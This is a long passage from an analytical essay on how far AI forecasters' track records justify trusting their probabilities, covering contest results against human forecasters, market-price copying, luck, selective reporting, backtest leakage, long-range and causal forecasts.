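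The theorems also set a stricter standard for knowledge than the judge needs. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) deals with data like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A long enough finite record can reveal the bias to any desired accuracy without showing whether a forecaster knew it from the start. A judge who wants a good forecast of the next toss has little reason to care, as long as the forecaster has learned the bias by then.

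Discrimination can be learned too. *Non-Asymptotic Calibration and Resolution* (Vovk, 2005) presents an algorithm that achieves both calibration and good discrimination on long sequences without assumptions about how the events arise. It can separate likely events from unlikely ones only as far as the data accompanying each question allow. Unlike calibration, discrimination on real questions therefore requires information about the individual events.

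Even a good score doesn't show how much information B lacks. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that proper scoring rules can compare two forecasters but cannot validate one alone, because nobody knows the best score that the events allow. B's 0.142 might be close to that limit, or a better-informed forecaster might have scored 0.05 on the same questions. B's score may also rest on someone else's information, since a forecaster that copied its probabilities from a prediction market would have the market's discrimination.

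## AI forecasters' records, allowing for chance, selection and copying

B's record is invented, but several AI forecasters now have real ones. By December 2026, the best of them were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the kinds of question that contests usually ask. That result helps justify a debater's priors only if the accuracy is the debater's own and the published scores are not merely the luckiest of many.

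### Contests against people

The cleanest comparison comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of the platform's top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It picked a team of ten bots by their scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot that reached the team by luck had no advantage in the comparison. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

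The head-to-head score compares the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros'. For example, the bots would score −20 if they gave 36% to the actual outcome and the Pros gave it 44%. In the table, the latest score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the earlier ones come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

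| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6, as the p-value implies |

The p-value for summer 2026 is 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5% of the time. Either team could really be several points better, so the result doesn't prove a tie. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The result also applies only to the best bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best ten bots were in 2024.

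AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In the round that ended in September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. No AI had won before. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, had built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, though, and the questions extended only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting startup Preseen, describes such placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

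Only ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, generated by a program from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above them on market questions. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is too high to reject equal accuracy. The Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI victory.

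The superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. FutureEval doesn't compare AI systems with superforecasters. It uses Metaculus Pros, who are a different group, as Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also written for Good Judgment. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but appears to have published no results from it by early December.

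In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal it, but the evidence that they beat it comes mainly from the Metaculus Cup and some ForecastBench rankings.

### Calibration and accuracy

None of these contests tested calibration separately, so matching the Pros' accuracy does not show that a bot team had superhuman calibration. The scores combine calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A team that tied with the Pros could have been better calibrated and worse at discrimination, or the reverse.

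An early claim of superhuman forecasting depended on a statistical correction. In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published the report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's summary of its own and others' analyses, the report's system had a corrected Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a crowd of people (lower is better). Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd, and nobody had corrected the crowd's forecasts in the same way. An informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions failed.

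The correction, called Platt scaling, uses resolved questions to fit a curve that stretches or compresses a forecaster's probabilities. For a forecaster that is too cautious, the curve might turn 70% into 78% and 30% into 22%. The order of the forecasts normally stays the same, so the improvement comes from calibration. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to two seasons of bot forecasts, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Correcting forecasts that were all 13 percentage points off would have about the same effect, so those bots were far from perfectly calibrated. Later bots may be much better, since many developers now apply such corrections, but nobody seems to have shown that AI forecasters are better calibrated than the best people.

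### What the market price contributes

For its market questions, ForecastBench gives participants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is a strong hint. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens is in effect a forecast of about 36%. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post based on 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus (2026) asks how much the participants added to the market's forecast.

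On each market question, the benchmark subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dominus tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None were significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, using a method meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results declared significant.

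Cassi's system came close, with a score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), as did the superforecasters' median forecast, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017). About 90 entries could plausibly have been no better or worse than the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look significantly better. Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it already ranked highest among the AI systems on the same leaderboard.

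Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the scoring compares them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, when the market had ten more days of news. Where both prices are known, the later one is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the earlier one. Dominus separately estimates that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have done by submitting the price they saw. This comparison is fairer, although it includes no test of significance.

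The Institute also ran its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Converted back from the leaderboard's index, the typical Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.24 without the price and 0.10 with it. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so nearly all the models' success on these questions came from the market price. Copying the price unchanged would have done better, scoring about 0.085.

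It is harder to tell how much the best systems rely on the market. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. But a skilled forecaster working independently would also often agree with a good market, and Dominus warns that a close match does not show how a forecaster arrived at its figure. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed about right. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. The system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one of its forecasts.

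If B earned its Brier score of 0.142 on questions where the market scored 0.140, its record would mainly be evidence that markets are accurate. It would also weaken the reliabilist argument for B's prior about the software that A and B are debating. No market has a price for that software's failure, so if B copied its earlier forecasts from a market, it must have reached this prior by a different method.

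A forecaster that fails to beat a market may still forecast well without seeing the price, because it could know as much as the traders do and so have nothing to add. The baseline models evidently knew less than the traders, but they had no access to current news, whereas the leading systems search for it. Nobody has published a comparison of the leading systems with and without the price. FutureEval is better evidence of what they can do unaided, since Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts, although a bot could still find other people's forecasts or market prices online. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest giving AI forecasters the crowd's forecast openly and measuring only how much they improve on it. A debater that improved on good prices across many questions would have strong evidence that it had information or judgment of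 its own.

### Luck in a single contest

Even without copying, the worse of two forecasters may get the better score. Suppose every event in a contest has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this and always says 50%, while a rival says 40% or 60% at random. The first forecaster's squared error is always 0.25. The rival's is 0.16 when it leans the right way and 0.36 when it leans the wrong way. Over 100 questions, the rival finishes ahead if it leans the right way at least 56 times, which is not very unusual. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) estimates that a forecaster who is ten points off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. A forecaster who is only five points off has the same chances over four times as many questions.

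Luck matters more in a contest with many entrants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, points out that the more accurate of two forecasters will probably beat the other, but the winner of a large tournament is often not one of the most accurate entrants. In the example above, a forecaster who knew every probability would finish first about one time in five against ten such rivals. Against fifty, it would finish first less than once in a thousand tournaments, because at least one rival would almost certainly be lucky enough to overcome its advantage in accuracy. Real contests are less extreme, since many events are easier to predict than a coin toss. In Aldous's simulations of forecasters with widely varying accuracy, the effect was strongest when some of them were very accurate.

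First place in the Metaculus Cup is therefore weaker evidence about Liang's bot than it seems. But the bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest at the time, and luck is less likely to explain both results than the win alone. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence about AI forecasters in general than one winner would be.

A lucky guess about one large event can also improve a forecaster's score on many questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI system forecasting the politics of 2025 before the 2024 presidential election. Suppose each of 100 policies has a 90% chance of adoption if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster gives every policy a 50% chance and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes that the first candidate will win gives every policy a 90% chance, scoring about 0.09 if that candidate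 wins and 0.73 otherwise. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but half the time the gambler will score far better than the honest forecaster. A hundred questions that depend this heavily on one election therefore provide little more evidence of skill than a single question.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximize the probability of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Bias can produce a winning AI system without anyone intending it. If developers test many systems with different biases, the one whose bias suits that year's events will score best. The remedy is to test a forecaster over several separate periods, with forecasts from before and after the large events, so that no single election or pandemic decides the result.

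### Choosing which results to show

Just as A could search B's record for a class with bad results, B or its developer can pick out the classes with good ones. Suppose B has no skill at all, and its forecasts fall into 50 categories, such as elections, software and sport. If the judge accepts any result that luck would produce only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one category passes is:

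1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

B could then truthfully report a statistically significant record in, say, software. The judge could bring the chance of a false success back down to about 5% by requiring a result that luck would produce only 0.1% of the time, but would have to know that there were 50 categories.

A selected record can look impressive without any skill behind it. In an old swindle, a tipster writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. The tipster then writes only to the 512 who received the correct tip, and splits them the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct tips in a row. Someone who made a single random guess each round would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so that person seems to have excellent evidence of the tipster's skill, but the scheme guaranteed that somebody would receive ten correct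 tips.

An AI developer could do the same more easily by running one model with 1,024 different prompts and publishing only the best set of forecasts, or by testing a long series of models and mentioning only the last. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers naturally abandon versions that score badly and keep one that scores well.

Selection can greatly reduce how much B's record should raise the judge's trust. In the earlier calculation, a reliable forecaster was four times as likely as an unreliable one to produce a record as good as B's. Suppose the probabilities were 20% and 5%. If the developer tried 20 independent versions and showed only the best, the probability of seeing such a record rises to 99% if all 20 are reliable and 64% if all are unreliable. The record is then only about 1.5 times as likely if B is reliable as if B is unreliable. The judge's trust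 in B rises from 50% to 61% instead of 80%, and the probability that the software fails, after the fault in the trial run, is 43% instead of 49.5%.

Trading profits raise the same problem. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. That is nearly sixteen doublings. If 400,000 people each started with $35 and bet everything they had on each of sixteen fair coin tosses, about six would finish with $2.3 million. The developer may well be highly skilled, and the complete list of trades would be good evidence either way, since luck rarely produces hundreds of small independent gains. But the newspaper reported the final sum because it was exceptional, and that sum doesn't show how many other traders lost their money.

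### Records on rare events

Disputes over priors often concern events that seldom happen, and here even an honest, complete record may be too short. Suppose one debater says that a certain kind of failure happens in 1% of cases and the other says 0.1%. After 300 cases without a failure, the first figure looks doubtful, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is 74%, which leaves about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one. The number of cases needed to rule out a failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate, so ruling out a rate as high as 0.1% takes about 3,000.

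NASA had far less evidence than this about the space shuttle. It had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle before it lost Challenger. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%, so those flights hardly supported the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. A's and B's figures are easier to test because they are higher. About 14 first-of-a-kind launches without a failure would cast the same doubt on B's 20%.

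A forecaster's average score barely reflects skill on rare events. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% is ten times too high, yet it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, too little to distinguish from chance in any contest. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. The first predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others, and scores 0.125. The second knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, and finishes ahead with about 0.10. A judge assessing the risk of a rare disaster would want the first forecaster despite its worse score.

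### Tests on past events

Backtesting lets developers ask far more questions and get the answers immediately. They give a model only the information available at some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. The danger is leakage, meaning that knowledge of the outcomes somehow reaches the model.

Some leakage comes from the questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 a question that might date from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have been settled only if the answer was no, and a model could infer that from the test date. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. Questions that a program writes from later news reports can leak differently, by asking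 about things nobody would have thought to ask about in advance, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Search engines can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got articles on American politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. The date was not so strongly associated with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result was also misdated. Even if every date were correct, the ranking would reflect what people later found important.

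A model's training data may also have included the outcomes. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data only as a guide for users, and Paleka and colleagues found signs that some models have information about later events. Telling a model to ignore this information does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models were asked to pretend not to know the outcomes, and their Brier scores still differed by 52% from those of forecasts made without that knowledge.

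The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't measure leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have learned the answers in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which would count as a sign of leakage under the usual check. This is probably because a model knows more about the world near its cutoff than a year later. Zhang and Stadie proved that no number of questions is enough to distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone. Equal scores before and after a model's cutoff don't rule out leakage either.

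Even a little leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give 20% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.64. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the squared error falls to 0.16. This drop is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. The gain is largest on events that surprised people at the time, which are also the ones where a forecaster can look most insightful.

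Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate the leakage. One is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, since a model's general knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized answers stop at once. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff means it cannot have learned any of the answers. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it, while the comparison model goes from 0.16 to 0.20 on the same questions. The comparison model's score worsens by 0.04 only because of the passage of time and the difficulty of the questions. The tested model's score worsens by 0.06, so the remaining 0.02 is leakage, and its corrected score before the cutoff is 0.14. The method assumes that without leakage both models' scores would have worsened equally. A comparison model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge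 would make the leakage look larger than it is.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on pairs of models, training one model in each pair on leaked answers, and the methods detected the leakage. On leading commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other cases that had looked suspicious on the usual check showed no significant leakage there. A good backtest may therefore be sound, but a judge can't tell from the score.

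### Records that are harder to distort

Developers can prevent leakage by recording forecasts before the events happen. If they want to keep the forecasts private, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which will no longer match if anybody changes the file. Recording forecasts in advance doesn't prevent selection, however. The tipster also sent out every tip in advance, and a dishonest developer could publish fingerprints of 1,024 files and later reveal only the file whose forecasts turned out best.

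Advance forecasts therefore also need full disclosure. The developer has to list every version it entered, every question each version faced and every forecast it made. Contests can also reduce the reward for answering selectively. Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score, because a high average over a few questions may be luck. In spring 2026, one bot's average would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st. ForecastBench treats a missing forecast as a forecast of 50%, and its leaderboard includes only entries that cover at least 95% of the questions.

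Competing forecasters should also answer the same questions. Hatch proposes a contest between AI systems and superforecasters with the same questions, starting time, access to information and scoring rules. When the questions differ, a ranking depends on statistical adjustments that few readers can follow. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, even though their forecasts dated from 2024 and had done no worse relative to the market. The benchmark had recalculated its scale because the market's average error on the questions had risen. Using the same questions does not show whether a forecaster copied, so the record should include any market price available when the forecaster answered.

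A FutureEval season lasts about four months, and by the end of it a developer may have replaced the model it entered. A debater's live record will therefore often belong to its predecessor, and only a backtest can cover the debater itself. Backtests have sometimes agreed with later live results. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that an AI system called the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest and 0.100 on live questions. However, the live test had only 64 questions, and they were not the ones in the backtest.

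## Whether forecasting skill carries over to the disputed questions

An AI forecaster's record may be honest, complete and free of leaked answers but still cover different kinds of questions from those in dispute. Contest questions are mostly about events that resolve within months, on subjects where the past is a fair guide. B uses its record to support a prior about a kind of software that nobody has built. Other disputed priors concern dates decades away, or the effects of decisions that may never be made. Most of the evidence on whether skill carries over to such questions comes from human forecasters, because AI systems have only recently begun to forecast well.

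### AI progress as an unfamiliar subject

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

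By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
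|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Larsen cited misses like these when arguing that a record in geopolitics is worth little on AI. Yet the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters did better on some other subjects, apparently including climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. A general doubt about rapid change would explain both results, since it would make a forecaster more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate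 about AI.

Such doubt usually improves a forecaster's score. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains how this can mislead anyone who selects forecasters by their records. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. In every year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who says 0% will score slightly better than one who says 2%, and the first catastrophe takes 50 years on average to arrive. Anyone who chose between them by score before that catastrophe would choose the forecaster who was wrong about the risk.

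The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. A judge would therefore have reached much the same view of long-run risk by deferring to the most accurate quarter of participants as by deferring to the least accurate. The near-term record was meant to help settle the dispute over that risk, but it did not. Skill may still carry over, since a study with only 38 questions and small differences in skill could easily miss a real connection.

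Choosing forecasters for their accuracy may not settle the disputed questions either. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that expected AI to cause large technological changes. The superforecasters the Institute recruited were more doubtful.

Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI had solved one by the time Alexander wrote in November, and he gives the forecast as an example of how top forecasters underestimate AI.

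### Whether the misses are one error

Some experts told Alexander that forecasters may have done nothing wrong, because an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. AI capabilities also tend to rise together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 might be a single error that critics have counted many times.

Correlation between the tournament's four AI results could remove most of the evidence against the superforecasters, but not all of it. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts', so the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. If instead the four results had to happen together or not at all, the chance under each group's probabilities could be no higher than the lowest of the four, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for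 the experts. The results would then favor the experts by less than 4 to 1.

The reply is weaker for the Millennium Problem. Forecasters who said 5% in the summer of 2026 already knew that they and others had underestimated AI in previous years. If they had corrected for that, their next forecast should have been as likely to be too high as too low. Alexander says they have underestimated the speed of AI's advances every year, which looks more like a bias than one piece of bad luck.

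The size of the bias is uncertain. Alexander refers readers to Ben Todd's long list of failed forecasts, but a list of failures leaves out the questions on which forecasters were right or expected too much. A judge would need every AI question that forecasters answered each year to work out how far to raise their probabilities.

Alexander suggests one possible cause, which is that good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly for what is special about the present. Reasoning from a big idea usually does worse, but it may do better in AI, where the big idea is that performance improves predictably as developers use more computing power. If so, a good record in other fields is evidence of a habit that makes forecasts about AI worse. The same could be true of debater A, whose 2% for the new software comes from the history of routine upgrades.

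### Dates decades away

Good forecasters keep much of their advantage when predicting events less than a year away. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied much longer periods. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, and prove it with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Some participants specialized in the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists.

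The table gives the groups' Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column gives the score a forecaster would have received by assigning every case the same probability of change, equal to the frequency of change that actually followed. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this is a demanding standard.

| Subject and period | Cases that changed | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
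|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the scores got worse with time, partly because more had changed after 25 years, which makes the questions harder for everyone. Comparing them with the base rate allows for this. On borders, specialists had about a third less error than the base rate at five years and only about an eighth less at 25. On nuclear weapons, they did no better than the base rate at five years, when almost nothing had changed, but had half its error at 25. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that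 did not.

Specialists and generalists were about equally well calibrated on nuclear weapons, with calibration errors of 0.002 and 0.003 over all periods, but the specialists' discrimination was twice as high, at 0.046 against 0.023. A judge who looked only at calibration would have missed nearly all of the specialists' advantage.

Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions. They deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, and participants had about a minute for each country. The nuclear result also depends on just India, Pakistan and North Korea. Because the study grouped people by profession, it supports the claim that specialist knowledge can remain useful for 25 years more strongly than the claim that a good short-term score identifies the people who have that knowledge.

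Long periods also introduce a kind of mistake that a short-term record cannot reveal. If a risk is the same in every five-year period, its total over several periods is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk in one period)^(number of periods)

At a constant rate, a 10% risk over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more gave lower long-run figures than this, apparently because they stayed too close to their first answer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-rate figures. A debater could be well calibrated on events a year away and still misjudge how a risk accumulates over decades.

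Sometimes a difference in skill doesn't help because the forecasts nearly agree. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But for the following century as a whole, the specialists gave 40% and the generalists 42%.

None of this measures AI systems, whose live records are too short. Alexander's ideal experiment would be to ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast what came next. The AI would also have to be free of the leakage that affects other tests on past events.

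### What would happen if

The dispute is about whether the software will fail if launched. If the judge's verdict stops the launch, that question never resolves. B's record on software can therefore include only systems that somebody decided to launch, and those may be safer than the rest.

Suppose a company has 100 new systems. Half are well built, and each of these has a 4% chance of failing in its first year. Each of the others has a 36% chance. If the company launched them all, 20 would fail on average. Instead it launches the 50 well-built systems and ten of the others, and on average 5.6 of these 60 fail, or about 9%. A forecaster who says that a system has a 9% chance of failing if the company launches it will be well calibrated. But if the judge orders the launch of a system chosen without regard to its quality, the correct forecast is 20%.

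The judge in this example needs a causal forecast, which gives the effect of an action. The 9% also reflects what the company's decision to launch reveals about a system. In Alexander's election example, voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak, so a Democratic victory could be a sign of a bad economy next year without causing it. A conditional forecast would reflect both the effect of the party's policies and the reason it won.

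Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they had partly misunderstood what a condition was. He doesn't say how much worse. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

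Those experts also described a way to build a causal forecast from conditional ones. A forecaster could estimate the economy's prospects under each election result for every combination of other relevant facts, such as whether the country was at war and whether the economy was already weak, and then compare cases that differed only in who won. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander knew of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important fact. In the software example, a forecaster who did not know which systems were well built would still say 9%.

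To score causal forecasts, researchers need to see what would have happened otherwise, which is possible in a game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future, and then the game continues. Researchers can also return to the saved game, change one thing, and play on. If a civilization went to war in 40 of 100 games continued from the original save, and in 55 of 100 with one of its allies removed, losing the ally would have raised the chance of war by about 15 percentage points. Games also provide many examples of rare events.

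*CivWorldBench* (2026) offers similar interventions in worlds where three to ten AI civilizations trade, form alliances and fight for hundreds of turns. Benchmarks like these can measure how much worse a model is at causal questions than at ordinary ones about the same game. Alexander thinks this gap might be about the same size in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. That is plausible, but it also assumes that a result from games transfers to the real world.

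Results from Freeciv may also show weaknesses that an average score hides. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the Lee team's benchmark to ask, for example, whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. A model can often answer such questions by extending a trend, but it will do badly if it is too confident and a war or conquest breaks the trend. The paper concludes in its subtitle that more capable language models "make worse forecasts when it matters most".

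### The treaty forecast

In an Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander refused to accept forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, despite the forecasters' record. He had written in the same article that it would be foolish to doubt AI forecasters on the kinds of question they had been tested on, but he knew of less evidence about how well they predict long-term, society-wide or truly strange events.

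In his defense, he pointed out that AI experts have a better record than superforecasters on AI progress. That is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' forecasts of AI's abilities. But the chance of a treaty depends largely on the decisions of two governments, and superforecasters built their reputation on political questions. Any bias they have about AI progress matters only as far as that progress affects whether there is a treaty.

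Some invented numbers show how far that might be. Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 10% chance, and thinks a treaty has a 5.5% chance if progress is fast and a 0.5% chance if it is slow. The forecast for the treaty is then:

0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

If the forecaster was badly wrong about AI and fast progress has a 90% chance, the same calculation gives a 5% chance of a treaty. The correction is large in relative terms, but a treaty remains unlikely. Alexander would need a reason to think fast progress makes a treaty much more likely than this, and fast progress could instead make both countries more determined to race.

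A forecasting service may not be able to supply the missing figure, which is the chance of a treaty given fast progress. Alexander asked the Institute's experts about telling an AI forecaster to pretend that it agreed with people who expect rapid progress. They said it would simply give higher numbers on everything related to AI, without working out the implications. The judge needs a forecast that is both about AI and conditional, so the forecaster's weakness on AI questions is combined with its weakness on conditional ones.

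Agreement between the services doesn't make up for the missing record either. Alexander also asked two of them whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. These answers show that the three forecasters reason alike about a distant question, but if they share a flaw in that reasoning, they will also agree when they are wrong.

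Alexander's allies could have accepted the 1% figure without giving up on the treaty. Their decision depends on how much their money and effort would raise its chance, and on what a treaty would achieve. The services' forecasts don't estimate the causal effect of that money and effort, or what a treaty would achieve.

### Checks that need no outcome

A judge who can't wait for an outcome can still ask B several related questions and see whether the answers fit together. Suppose B gives the software a 20% chance of failing, a trial run a 30% chance of finding a fault, and failure a 56% chance after a fault and a 15% chance without one. These last three figures imply that the chance of failure is:

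0.3 × 56% + 0.7 × 15% = 27%

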